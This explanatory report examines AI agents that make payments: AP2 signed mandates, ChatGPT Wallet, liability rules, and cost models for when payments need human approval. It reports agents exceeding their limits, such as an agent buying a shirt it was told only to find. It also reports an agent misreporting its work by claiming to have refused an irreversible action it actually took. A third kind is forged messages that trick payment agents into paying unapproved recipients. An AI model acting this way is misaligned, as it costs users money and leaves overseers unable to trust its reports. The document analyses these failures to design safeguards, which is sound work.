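An agent's own report may also be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A notice from the bank would be more reliable, as the card alert was in Fowler's case. For a scheduled transfer, the bank would have to send that notice before the deadline and include the supplier's name and account number, so the owner could tell which Martinez Supply was about to be paid.

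## Google's payment protocol and permission given in advance

The classification schemes determine for each action whether an agent must ask for approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a person approve a range of payments in advance by signing a set of limits. The agent can then make any payment within those limits while the person is away.

AP2 is a shared set of message formats and checks that lets an agent from one company buy from a shop that uses another company's payment software. Google announced it in September 2025. The first version covered card payments made while the user was present, and version 0.2 added purchases made in the user's absence. In April 2026, PPC Land reported that Google had given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure logins. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing payment standards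 from AP2, according to the FIDO Alliance.

Each permission takes the form of a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may buy or spend. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. The first of these companies is the "credential provider", often a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment.

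### Signing an exact basket

The documentation uses the example of a pair of gold trainers that costs $199. Suppose a runner asks her agent to buy them and stays to approve the purchase. Under AP2's *Flow Examples*, the process would be:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model.
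3. The screen shows the runner the purchase. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token that stands in for her card.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with its basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
6. The processor takes the payment, and the agent gets signed receipts.

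Both mandates contain a code computed from the shop's signed basket. If anyone changes the shoe or the price, the code no longer matches and the purchase fails. An agent therefore can't show the runner a price of $199 and pay $299.

AP2 assumes that hidden instructions could take over any agent, so these checks don't depend on the agent behaving correctly. That is a clear improvement on Operator, where the agent itself had to recognise that it was about to buy Fowler's eggs. But the checks still depend on the screen being accurate, and Bybit's signers approved a theft because their screens showed false information. The company that supplies the agent may also run the screen and sign the mandates with its own key, as long as the agent can't use that key. The shop then has to rely on the company's claim that a person approved.

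### Signing limits beforehand

Now suppose the trainers are out of stock and the runner has to leave. She signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished basket. The documentation's example has these:

| Limit | Value | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | One pair of the gold trainers, women's size 9 | The shop |
| Seller | One named shop | The shop and the credential provider |
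| Price | Up to $200 | The credential provider |
| Time | One hour from signing | Both |

When the trainers come back in stock at $199, the agent fills in "closed" mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without it. The shop and the credential provider each compare the closed mandate with the limits that the runner signed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this comparison to run in ordinary code too.

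The checker treats any type of limit it doesn't recognise as failed. The shop or the credential provider can then bring the runner back to approve the exact basket. If she doesn't respond, the purchase doesn't happen.

The runner has approved any price up to $200, not $199 in particular. For a single pair of shoes, that makes little difference. AP2 also allows mandates that an agent can use repeatedly, with a list of approved recipients and a total budget. If the New Mexico manufacturer's suppliers accepted AP2, the owner could sign one mandate each morning for up to 60 payments and $30,000 in total, instead of approving each payment separately. A misled agent could still pay the wrong supplier on the list, but it could not pay anyone off the list or spend more than $30,000.

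For someone using such a mandate, the main question is how much damage an agent could do within the limits. That depends on the budget and the list of recipients as well as on whether each payment is reversible. People may read one broad request more carefully than many small ones, as Claude Code's users seemed to do with plans, but the owner has to sign the mandate before seeing what the agent will choose.

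The limits also have to mean the same thing to everyone who checks them. AP2 defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, so $200 is written as 20000. But the documentation also gives 100.50 as an example of the same field, and its example of a budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the agent's software wrote 20000 to mean $200 and the credential provider's software read it as dollars, the real limit would be $20,000, even if the runner saw $200 on the screen. Citibank's staff sent out $894 million by mistake after a similar misunderstanding of software fields.

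### How a mandate ends

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, but it doesn't require an expiry time. A one-hour mandate is enough to buy shoes that are about to come back into stock. An agent waiting for a price to fall might need a mandate that lasts months, during which the user may forget about it or buy the item elsewhere.

AP2 has no set procedure for withdrawing a mandate early. It advises the agent's supplier to let users manage their active mandates and to notify them even when the agent acts alone. If the runner changes her mind after ten minutes, she has to rely on the supplier to stop the agent, or ask her bank to block the card. A stop switch at the bank, like the one India has proposed, would be more dependable because it doesn't need the agent to cooperate.

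An agent might also try to use a single-purchase mandate twice. AP2 forbids this unless the first attempt has failed, and relies on the part of the agent that runs on ordinary code to prevent it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject a duplicate, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the agent's own safeguard failed and nobody else checked, the runner could be charged $398 for two pairs of trainers despite a $200 limit.

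### A purchase that meets every limit

In another AP2 example, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent has to turn this request into limits that other companies' software can check.

| What the user asked for | How a mandate could express it |
| --- | --- |
| Two tickets | A quantity of two |
| This concert | A list of acceptable tickets |
| No more than $1,000 | A price limit |
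| Close to the main stage | Only through the agent's choice of tickets for the list |

Suppose the agent's list includes a block called "Stage Side", which is near the stage but behind a row of loudspeakers that hide the band. The user glances at the list and signs. The agent then buys two nonrefundable tickets in that block for $940. The quantity, concert and price all pass the checks, and so does the block, because it is on the list. The seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

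AP2 lets a seller require the user's confirmation if a request isn't for a specific product. Here the request looked specific, so the seller had no reason to ask for it.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives a more expensive example. An agent plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded Integria AI, wants mandates to record what the user cares about and when the agent must ask. One suggested condition is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

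This condition is close to the rule under test, and AP2 would allow it, since anyone can define a new kind of limit. The condition would have stopped the concert tickets and the flights. But shops would have to describe their refund terms in a form that software can check, and AP2 leaves the contents of the basket to other standards. In AP2's example, the returns policy is just the phrase "30-day returns". The condition also wouldn't have stopped the plane ticket to Japan in OpenAI's white paper, because the ticket was refundable at first.

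### Cards and stablecoins

AP2 works with any type of payment, and its developers provide sample software for both cards and stablecoins. The same mandates can be used for either, but the buyer's chances of recovering the money differ.

| What went wrong | Paid by card | Paid in stablecoins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goods never arrive | The buyer can seek a chargeback | The buyer needs the seller's agreement, unless the payment went through a refund program |
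| The payment broke a signed limit | The mandate supports the buyer's dispute | The mandate proves the error, but nobody has to return the tokens |
| The payment met every limit but the buyer didn't want it | The buyer mostly depends on the seller's returns policy | The buyer depends on the seller's returns policy |

The card is much safer in the first two cases but only slightly safer in the third. A signed mandate may make the third kind of payment harder to reverse, because AP2 gives the shop a copy of the checkout mandate to use as evidence in disputes. The concert seller can therefore show that the buyer approved "Stage Side". The rule under test would treat the $940 card payment as reversible, although the buyer has no obvious grounds for reversing it.

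A user can at least prevent an agent from using the weaker option on its own, because a payment mandate can list the permitted means of payment. The runner could allow only a credit card while she is away and approve any stablecoin payment herself. AP2's developers also plan to support instant bank transfers, and the same precaution would make sense for those transfers.

### ChatGPT's wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet for agents that still requires approval of every purchase. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet is initially available through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, to adults in the United States who pay for ChatGPT Pro.

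Before each ChatGPT Wallet purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date only after this approval, and the agent never sees the real card. The wallet keeps a record of what the user allowed.

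An agent that doesn't ask for approval therefore gets no token and can't pay through the wallet. This prevents the failure that led to the $31 eggs, unless the user has also logged the agent in to a shop that holds a saved card, as Fowler did. The user can still approve a purchase without reading the total, because a fingerprint only shows who approved it.

The rule under test would allow most of these purchases without approval, because they are card payments. OpenAI is stricter for now but expects that to change. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's plan for users to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time. Users would approve such purchases in advance, much as AP2 users do when they are not present for a purchase. Wagman welcomes the change and calls an agent that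 needs approval every time "a faster checkout button".

Users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items, but shops still handle returns. Someone who approves the wrong shoes by mistake will usually have to return them under the shop's policy.

### Records and liability

AP2's records can show what each party saw and signed, but they don't determine who bears a loss. Two critics address this gap in different ways.

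In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), researcher Aashis Luitel describes an agent told to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway, using access to the shop that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel wants signed records that follow a task from one company to the next, with a check before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

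AP2 could supply much of that chain. The user never signed a mandate for the shirt, so a shop that followed AP2 would have refused the order, but a shop that takes orders through an existing login would still have accepted it.

Better records would do less to answer Wagman's objection, because the holiday agent had permission for everything it bought. A signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted. Wagman also doubts that the companies writing these standards will settle liability themselves, since each would prefer someone else to take the loss.

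Google says in the AP2 documentation's FAQ that the protocol supplies evidence to help payment networks establish who is accountable. A card network can compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of the dispute. This should work well if an agent paid $250 under a $200 limit. For the concert tickets, the network would find no difference between the two. The specification leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

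Visa took a similar approach before either article appeared. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa would handle disputes over purchases in ChatGPT under essentially the same rules as other disputes. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) added that Visa would handle chargebacks and refunds, and that users could cap an agent's spending and restrict which shops it could use. Keeping the existing rules gives buyers familiar protection. But those rules mostly concern whether the buyer authorised the payment and whether the shop delivered, and in Wagman's example the buyer did authorise the payment and the shop did deliver.

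### An agent that exceeds its instructions under US law

Regulation E gives US consumers less protection when they lend someone a debit card. The regulation, which also contains the right to cancel remittances, counts a transfer as unauthorised only if someone else made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. This definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's authority has ended. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person exceeds their authority, as when a relative borrows a card to buy groceries and also buys a television.

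If the same reasoning applies to an AI agent, the person who asked for a shirt search would probably be liable for the shirt. Telling the bank that the agent no longer has authority would protect them only against later purchases. The user would have an even weaker case for disputing the concert tickets, because they signed for the tickets and received them.

The reasoning may not apply. Regulation E defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the user gave access to the company behind the agent. A user whose wallet hides the card number from the agent could reply that the agent never had the means of access.

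Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a use isn't unauthorised if the person had apparent authority, so the claim might still fail if the shop had good reason to think the agent was allowed to buy. Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. Regulation E has no equivalent, so debit card users have to rely on the card network's chargeback rules. Neither regulation generally protects a business like the manufacturer, apart from some limits on liability for business credit cards.

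PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a discussion of this difference between credit and debit cards at a banking conference in November. An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, though current law doesn't require this. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law. A court can't order software to pay damages, according to the analysis, so it has to hold a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal party responsible.

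Wagman suggests settling the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip cards responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards. For the shirt, the party best placed to prevent the loss cheaply is almost certainly the AI provider, which had the instruction not to buy. The concert tickets are less clear, because the provider could have trained its agent to check the view, but the user could also have looked up "Stage Side" before signing. A rule that always made the provider bear the loss would give users less reason to read what they approve.

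### Human oversight in banks

Banks face the same choice when they use agents in their own operations. In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, consulted on sound practices for using AI in finance. It asked respondents whether its draft had the right balance between the risks of AI in general and those of newer forms, including agents.

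JPMorgan Chase's July *Response to Consultation* said the bank's practices broadly matched the concepts in the draft. The bank proposed that firms decide in advance when an agent should stop and defer to a person, based on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. Reversibility is one of four considerations, so a large transfer between a bank's own accounts could need approval even though the bank could reverse it.

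JPMorgan Chase called human involvement an important safeguard, "particularly for irreversible or high-impact actions". It warned that human review has practical limits when agents take many steps or work together, and wanted automatic controls that can block an action before it takes effect. For lower-risk systems, it thought occasional human checks could be enough. The bank has an interest in flexible rules. It asked the Board for illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements, and gave no threshold above which a person should approve a payment.

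JPMorgan Chase suggested that firms check whether approval is working by looking at how often people approve, change or override an agent's proposals, since the pattern can reveal rubber-stamping. A bank would also need to plant some errors, as in Anthropic's study, to find out whether reviewers catch them. JPMorgan Chase also wanted firms to record how authority passes from one agent to another, which AP2's current version leaves out.

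## Calculating when to require approval, a waiting period or neither

Anyone who writes a mandate or sets a threshold has to decide which payments are worth checking, and how. Economists partly answered this question in the 1970s by studying decisions to build on wild land.

### Why waiting can be worth money

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined irreversible choices. An owner who builds on a forest this year can't restore it next year, but one who waits can still build. The usual method compares the average benefits of building and not building as they look today. It ignores what the owner may learn by next year, so it undervalues waiting.

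Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this missing value is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. But it is zero unless the owner can learn something by waiting, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* also explains.

Suppose the New Mexico manufacturer receives a $10,000 invoice that has a 5% chance of being exposed as false tomorrow. If the invoice is genuine, paying it leaves the firm $1,000 better off, because the supplier keeps delivering. If it is false, the firm can't recover the money. The firm has three options:

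- **Pay today:** 95% × $1,000 − 5% × $10,000 = $450
- **Never pay:** $0
- **Decide tomorrow:** 95% × $1,000 = $950, less the cost of a day's delay

If the firm compared only the first two options, it would pay today. Deciding tomorrow is worth $500 more, so the firm should wait unless a day's delay costs more than that. Waiting would gain only $250 if the firm could recover half of a mistaken payment, and nothing if it could recover all of it, because it could then pay today and take the money back tomorrow.

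Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, here $500, from the net value of postponing. If the day's delay cost $20, the net value would be $480, and whether to wait should depend on that figure.

Economists later disputed how far the argument applies to choices of degree, such as how much land to build on. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argued that it holds widely for these choices too. The dispute matters little for invoices, because a firm normally either pays an invoice or doesn't.

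### The cost of each option

The invoice example assumed that the firm would certainly learn the truth. Real checks miss some errors, so the calculation needs a few more quantities. The values here are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | $20,000 transfer | $50 card purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | Chance that the payment is wrong | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *L* | Amount | $20,000 | $50 |
| *r* | Share of a wrong payment that the firm can recover afterwards | 10% | 90% |
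| *d* | Chance that an approver catches the error | 80% | 80% |
| *q* | Chance that someone catches it during a waiting period | 50% | 50% |
| *a* | Cost of approval | $2 | $2 |
| *w* | Cost of waiting | $1 | $1 |

Without a check, the firm loses *pL*(1 − *r*) on average. For the transfer, 0.2% of $20,000 is $40, and recovering a tenth of that leaves $36. Each check removes part of this loss but adds a cost.

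| Option | Expected cost | $20,000 transfer | $50 card purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | *pL*(1 − *r*) | $36.00 | $0.01 |
| Approval | *a* + *pL*(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) | $9.20 | $2.00 |
| Waiting period | *w* + *pL*(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) | $19.00 | $1.01 |

Requiring approval is the cheapest option for the transfer, while the card purchase is cheapest with no check. The purchase would not need a check even if the firm could recover none of the money, because the loss without one would still be only ten cents.

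Once losses are included, approval costs less than waiting when *a* − *w* < *pL*(1 − *r*)(*d* − *q*). The left side is the extra cost of approval itself, and the right side is the extra loss it prevents. For the transfer, approval itself costs $1 more than waiting and prevents another $10.80 in losses.

Weather forecasters use similar arithmetic to decide when to issue a warning. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds to this calculation the chance that people act on the warning, which resembles the chance that a check on a payment works.

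*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to software that reads figures from financial documents. It notes that the calculation may also need to include errors that reviewers introduce. For example, an approver might refuse a genuine invoice. If the manufacturer's owner wrongly refused one in 100 genuine payments, and each refusal cost $50 to sort out, approval would cost about 50 cents more per payment.

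### How large a payment has to be

If only the amount and the recoverable share change, the formulas give these thresholds.

| Cheapest option | 10% recoverable | 90% recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | Up to about $1,110 | Up to $10,000 |
| Waiting period | About $1,110 to $1,850 | $10,000 to about $16,700 |
| Approval | Above about $1,850 | Above about $16,700 |

Being able to recover 90% instead of 10% makes each threshold nine times as high, but a large enough payment still needs approval. The rule under test therefore requires approval for some payments that don't need it, such as a two-dollar instant transfer, where the expected loss without approval is less than half a cent. It also exempts some payments that do need approval, such as a $20,000 card payment, where approval would cut the expected cost from $4.00 to $2.80.

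Waiting is cheapest for only a narrow range of payments because approval costs just a dollar more than waiting. If approval required an accountant's time and cost $10, waiting would be cheapest for mostly irrecoverable payments from about $1,110 to $16,700.

The cost of approval also depends on how busy the approver is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one approver, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. It counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay separately. If the approver has a one-in-four chance of being available in any given hour, even a single request waits about four hours on average for an answer. Other requests make the wait longer, so a cost of $2 per approval that is right for a quiet morning may be far too low for a busy one.

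Wang and colleagues found that no method that ranks each agent's question separately can always choose the best one to answer first. In simulations, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delayed each other cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. They assumed that the person always answered correctly, but a tired approver may not.

### A waiting period that nobody watches

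If nobody learns of the $20,000 transfer while the firm is holding it, *q* is zero and the waiting period costs $37. That is $1 more than having no check, because the supplier waits and the firm catches nothing. Under the rule being tested, the agent could still send this payment without human approval.

A good alert could help the firm catch many more errors during the waiting period. Waiting would become cheaper than approval if the firm caught more than about 77% of them.

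The same calculation helps set the length of the hold. If extending it from an hour to a day raised the chance of catching an error from 40% to 50%, the firm would save another $3.60 on average, so the longer hold would be worthwhile only if the extra 23 hours cost less than that.

### Approvers who stop reading

Approval of the transfer costs $9.20 only if the approver catches 80% of errors. If the approver catches less than about 53%, a waiting period costs less than approval. If the approver caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in long sessions, approval would cost $36.20, slightly more than having no check.

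Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending 64% of 125 proposed actions for review let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all 125 let 57% through. This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed and still needs to be tested on real reviewers.

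Suppose that each day the manufacturer pays 20 invoices of $5,000 and 40 of $200 by instant transfer. The owner catches 80% of errors in the first 20 requests but only 20% of errors in later ones. The other values are the same as for the $20,000 transfer.

| Invoices that need approval | Cost of approvals | Expected loss | Total per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $194.40 | $194.40 |
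| The 20 large ones | $40.00 | $50.40 | $90.40 |
| All 60, in random order | $120.00 | $116.64 | $236.64 |

Requiring approval for every invoice costs more than requiring it for none. It also leads to more than twice the losses of requiring approval only for large invoices, because the owner wastes attention on $200 payments and then misses errors in $5,000 ones.

The owner may not notice this decline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them.

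### Using both checks

The firm could require approval for the $20,000 transfer and then hold it for a day. If the two checks catch errors independently, 20% × 50% = 10% of the unchecked loss remains. The total cost is $2 + $1 + $3.60 = $6.60, which is less than with either check alone.

But the checks may not be independent. An owner who is fooled by a forged invoice when approving it will probably still be fooled later that day. Adding the hold saves money only if it catches more than about 14% of the errors that the approver missed. At 10%, the two checks together would cost $9.48, more than approval alone.

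The second check is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first. A bookkeeper could compare the held payment with the purchase order, or phone the supplier on a number already on file. At Citibank, three people approved a mistaken payment before a routine comparison of debits and credits revealed the error.

### When delay does the damage

Waiting is attractive because it usually keeps open the choice to pay or cancel, but a late payment can cause harm that paying the next day may not repair. For example, a firm can lose a contract, or someone's medical treatment can be delayed. The OECD discusses the same difficulty in climate policy, where delay can avoid wasted spending but also allow irreversible warming.

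*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested this problem on simulated online orders. A merchant's records disagreed about whether the customer's payment had gone through, and the software had to decide whether to ship the goods. Shipping was irreversible, but the customer cancelled if the goods had not shipped within eight minutes.

One policy took no irreversible step until an authoritative source confirmed a payment's outcome. On average, it did $31.37 worse per order than a reference policy that was given the outcome in advance. A policy that shipped at the first encouraging sign did $163.61 worse than the reference. However, when the outcome came after the shipping deadline, the cautious policy fell short of the reference by an average of $245.16.

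The cost of waiting should include the harm from delay. Suppose the $20,000 transfer releases a shipment, and holding it for a day creates a 1% chance that the firm misses a deadline and loses $5,000. This adds $50 to the cost of waiting, raising it from $19 to $69. Skipping the check would still cost $36, and approval would cost $9.20 if someone answered promptly.

If the approver doesn't answer, paying unchecked has an expected loss of $36, while missing the deadline would cost the firm $5,000 if the invoice is genuine. The firm should therefore let the payment go through just before the deadline, unless the chance of an error is above about 22%. The approval step then becomes, in effect, a cancellation period that ends at the deadline.

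Scammers can exploit such an exception by inventing deadlines, so the firm should take the date from its own contract, not the invoice. If the urgency appears only in the request, the firm has reason to raise its estimate of the chance of fraud.

A modest risk of serious harm from delay can outweigh the expected loss on a small payment. At the values used here, a $500 transfer has an expected loss of 90 cents if it goes through unchecked. Holding the transfer would save only part of that, so delaying it makes little sense if a relative needs the money for hospital treatment.

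### A hundred small payments

An agent could split the $20,000 transfer into a hundred payments of $200. Each has an unchecked loss of 36 cents, so leaving it unchecked is the cheapest option. Together they have the same $36 unchecked loss as the single transfer, but a threshold on single payments could miss it.

The calculation should use the total of the hundred payments. If the owner can review them in one list for $2, and catches errors as reliably as when reviewing a single payment, the cost is again $9.20. A daily limit can automatically trigger the request to review the list.

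Payments with the same average loss can also differ in how much the firm might lose at once. If the hundred payments go wrong independently, the firm has about an 18% chance of losing money, usually $180. If a single fault makes all of them go wrong together, as at Knight Capital, the firm has a 0.2% chance of losing $18,000. The average loss is $36 in both cases, but only the second could leave the firm unable to pay its staff.

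*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which errors spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. In one example, the initial expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing nothing would be cheapest if errors didn't spread, but at the example's rate of spread, the firm should review about a fifth of the actions. That share depends on assumed values, but the model gives a reason to check some payments that look too small to be worth checking.

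### When nobody knows the error rate

A new agent has no record to estimate the chance of a wrong payment from. Even after 500 payments without an error, an agent's error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, by a standard rule of thumb. The firm would need about 1,500 error-free payments to lower that limit to 0.2%.

A system's average accuracy is also little help in deciding which payments to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same overall reliability.

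A wrong estimate matters only if it changes the decision, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains for software that sends doubtful AI answers to a person. Precise estimates are therefore useful mainly for payments near a threshold. For the $20,000 transfer, approval costs less than a waiting period or no check if more than about one payment in 5,400 is wrong, so the decision is the same whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%. For the $50 card purchase, no check is cheapest unless at least 40% of payments are wrong, and a firm whose agent makes that many errors should stop using it.

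This reply is weaker when someone is trying to deceive the agent. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks from a public contest against payment agents running on 14 models. Where the rules allowed payments only to certain recipients, the agents paid someone else in about 0.2% of the tests, but two of the 790 attack sessions accounted for half of these failures. One trick, a forged message confirming that the agent had already verified the recipient, worked dozens of times as often as the average attack. A firm that measured a 0.2% error rate would badly underestimate its risk once an attacker found that trick.

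The attacker also chooses the amount, so the firm should cap its possible loss regardless of the error rate. When Uchibeke added a check outside the model that compared each payment with the permitted recipients and limits, no payment went to a forbidden recipient. His company develops checks of this kind, and the test did not measure how often they would block legitimate payments. If an attacker persuades the agent to overpay a permitted recipient, such a check will block the payment only if the amount exceeds a limit.

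### Severity beyond the amount

The formulas already treat severity and reversibility separately. A $2 million payment that is 90% recoverable puts $200,000 at risk, while an irrecoverable $20 payment puts $20 at risk.

However, the payment amount can understate the harm. If losing $18,000 would make the manufacturer miss payroll and lose a major customer, the full damage might be $500,000. At the same 0.2% error rate, the average loss without a check would be $1,000 instead of $36. The firm should use the full damage in the calculation, including harm that remains after it recovers the money. If a loss could bankrupt the firm, it may reasonably pay more for a check than the average loss would justify, as people do when they buy insurance.

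*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weighing reversibility alongside an action's scope, cost and novelty, and the agent's confidence. Most of these factors fit into the formulas. An unfamiliar supplier or an uncertain agent raises the chance of an error, and effects on other people increase the damage. The guide also recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, and it classifies purchases as irreversible. Requiring approval for the $50 purchase would cost $2 and prevent less than a cent of expected loss.

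### Convenience and safety

Letting an agent act alone saves people's time but exposes them to more of its errors. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) measures both in the same units by adding a penalty for errors to the cost of running the agent. If the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, skipping a two-minute approval of the $20,000 transfer saves $2 but adds $28.80 in expected losses, so approval would be worthwhile even if it took 28 minutes. Two minutes is far too long to spend approving the $50 card purchase.

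Checks that make an agent safer can also save its user time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and corrected their mistakes. The researchers placed checks during each task at points chosen to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work. Participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them (81%) preferred the earlier checks. A manufacturer's agent could save the owner time in the same way by confirming the supplier with the owner before preparing ten payments.

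Zhou and colleagues minimised time, and their method treats a mistake as work that the user can redo. Redoing an instant transfer to a thief won't recover the money. A schedule that minimises time alone might put the next check after the money has left, so a large transfer also needs a check just before the agent sends it.

Who chooses the settings matters too. The manufacturer's owner saves the two minutes and bears the $28.80, so has reason to weigh both. A company that sells agents gains customers when its product interrupts them less, but may bear little of the loss from a wrong payment. If it chooses the default settings, it has an incentive to require approval less often than its customers' losses would justify.
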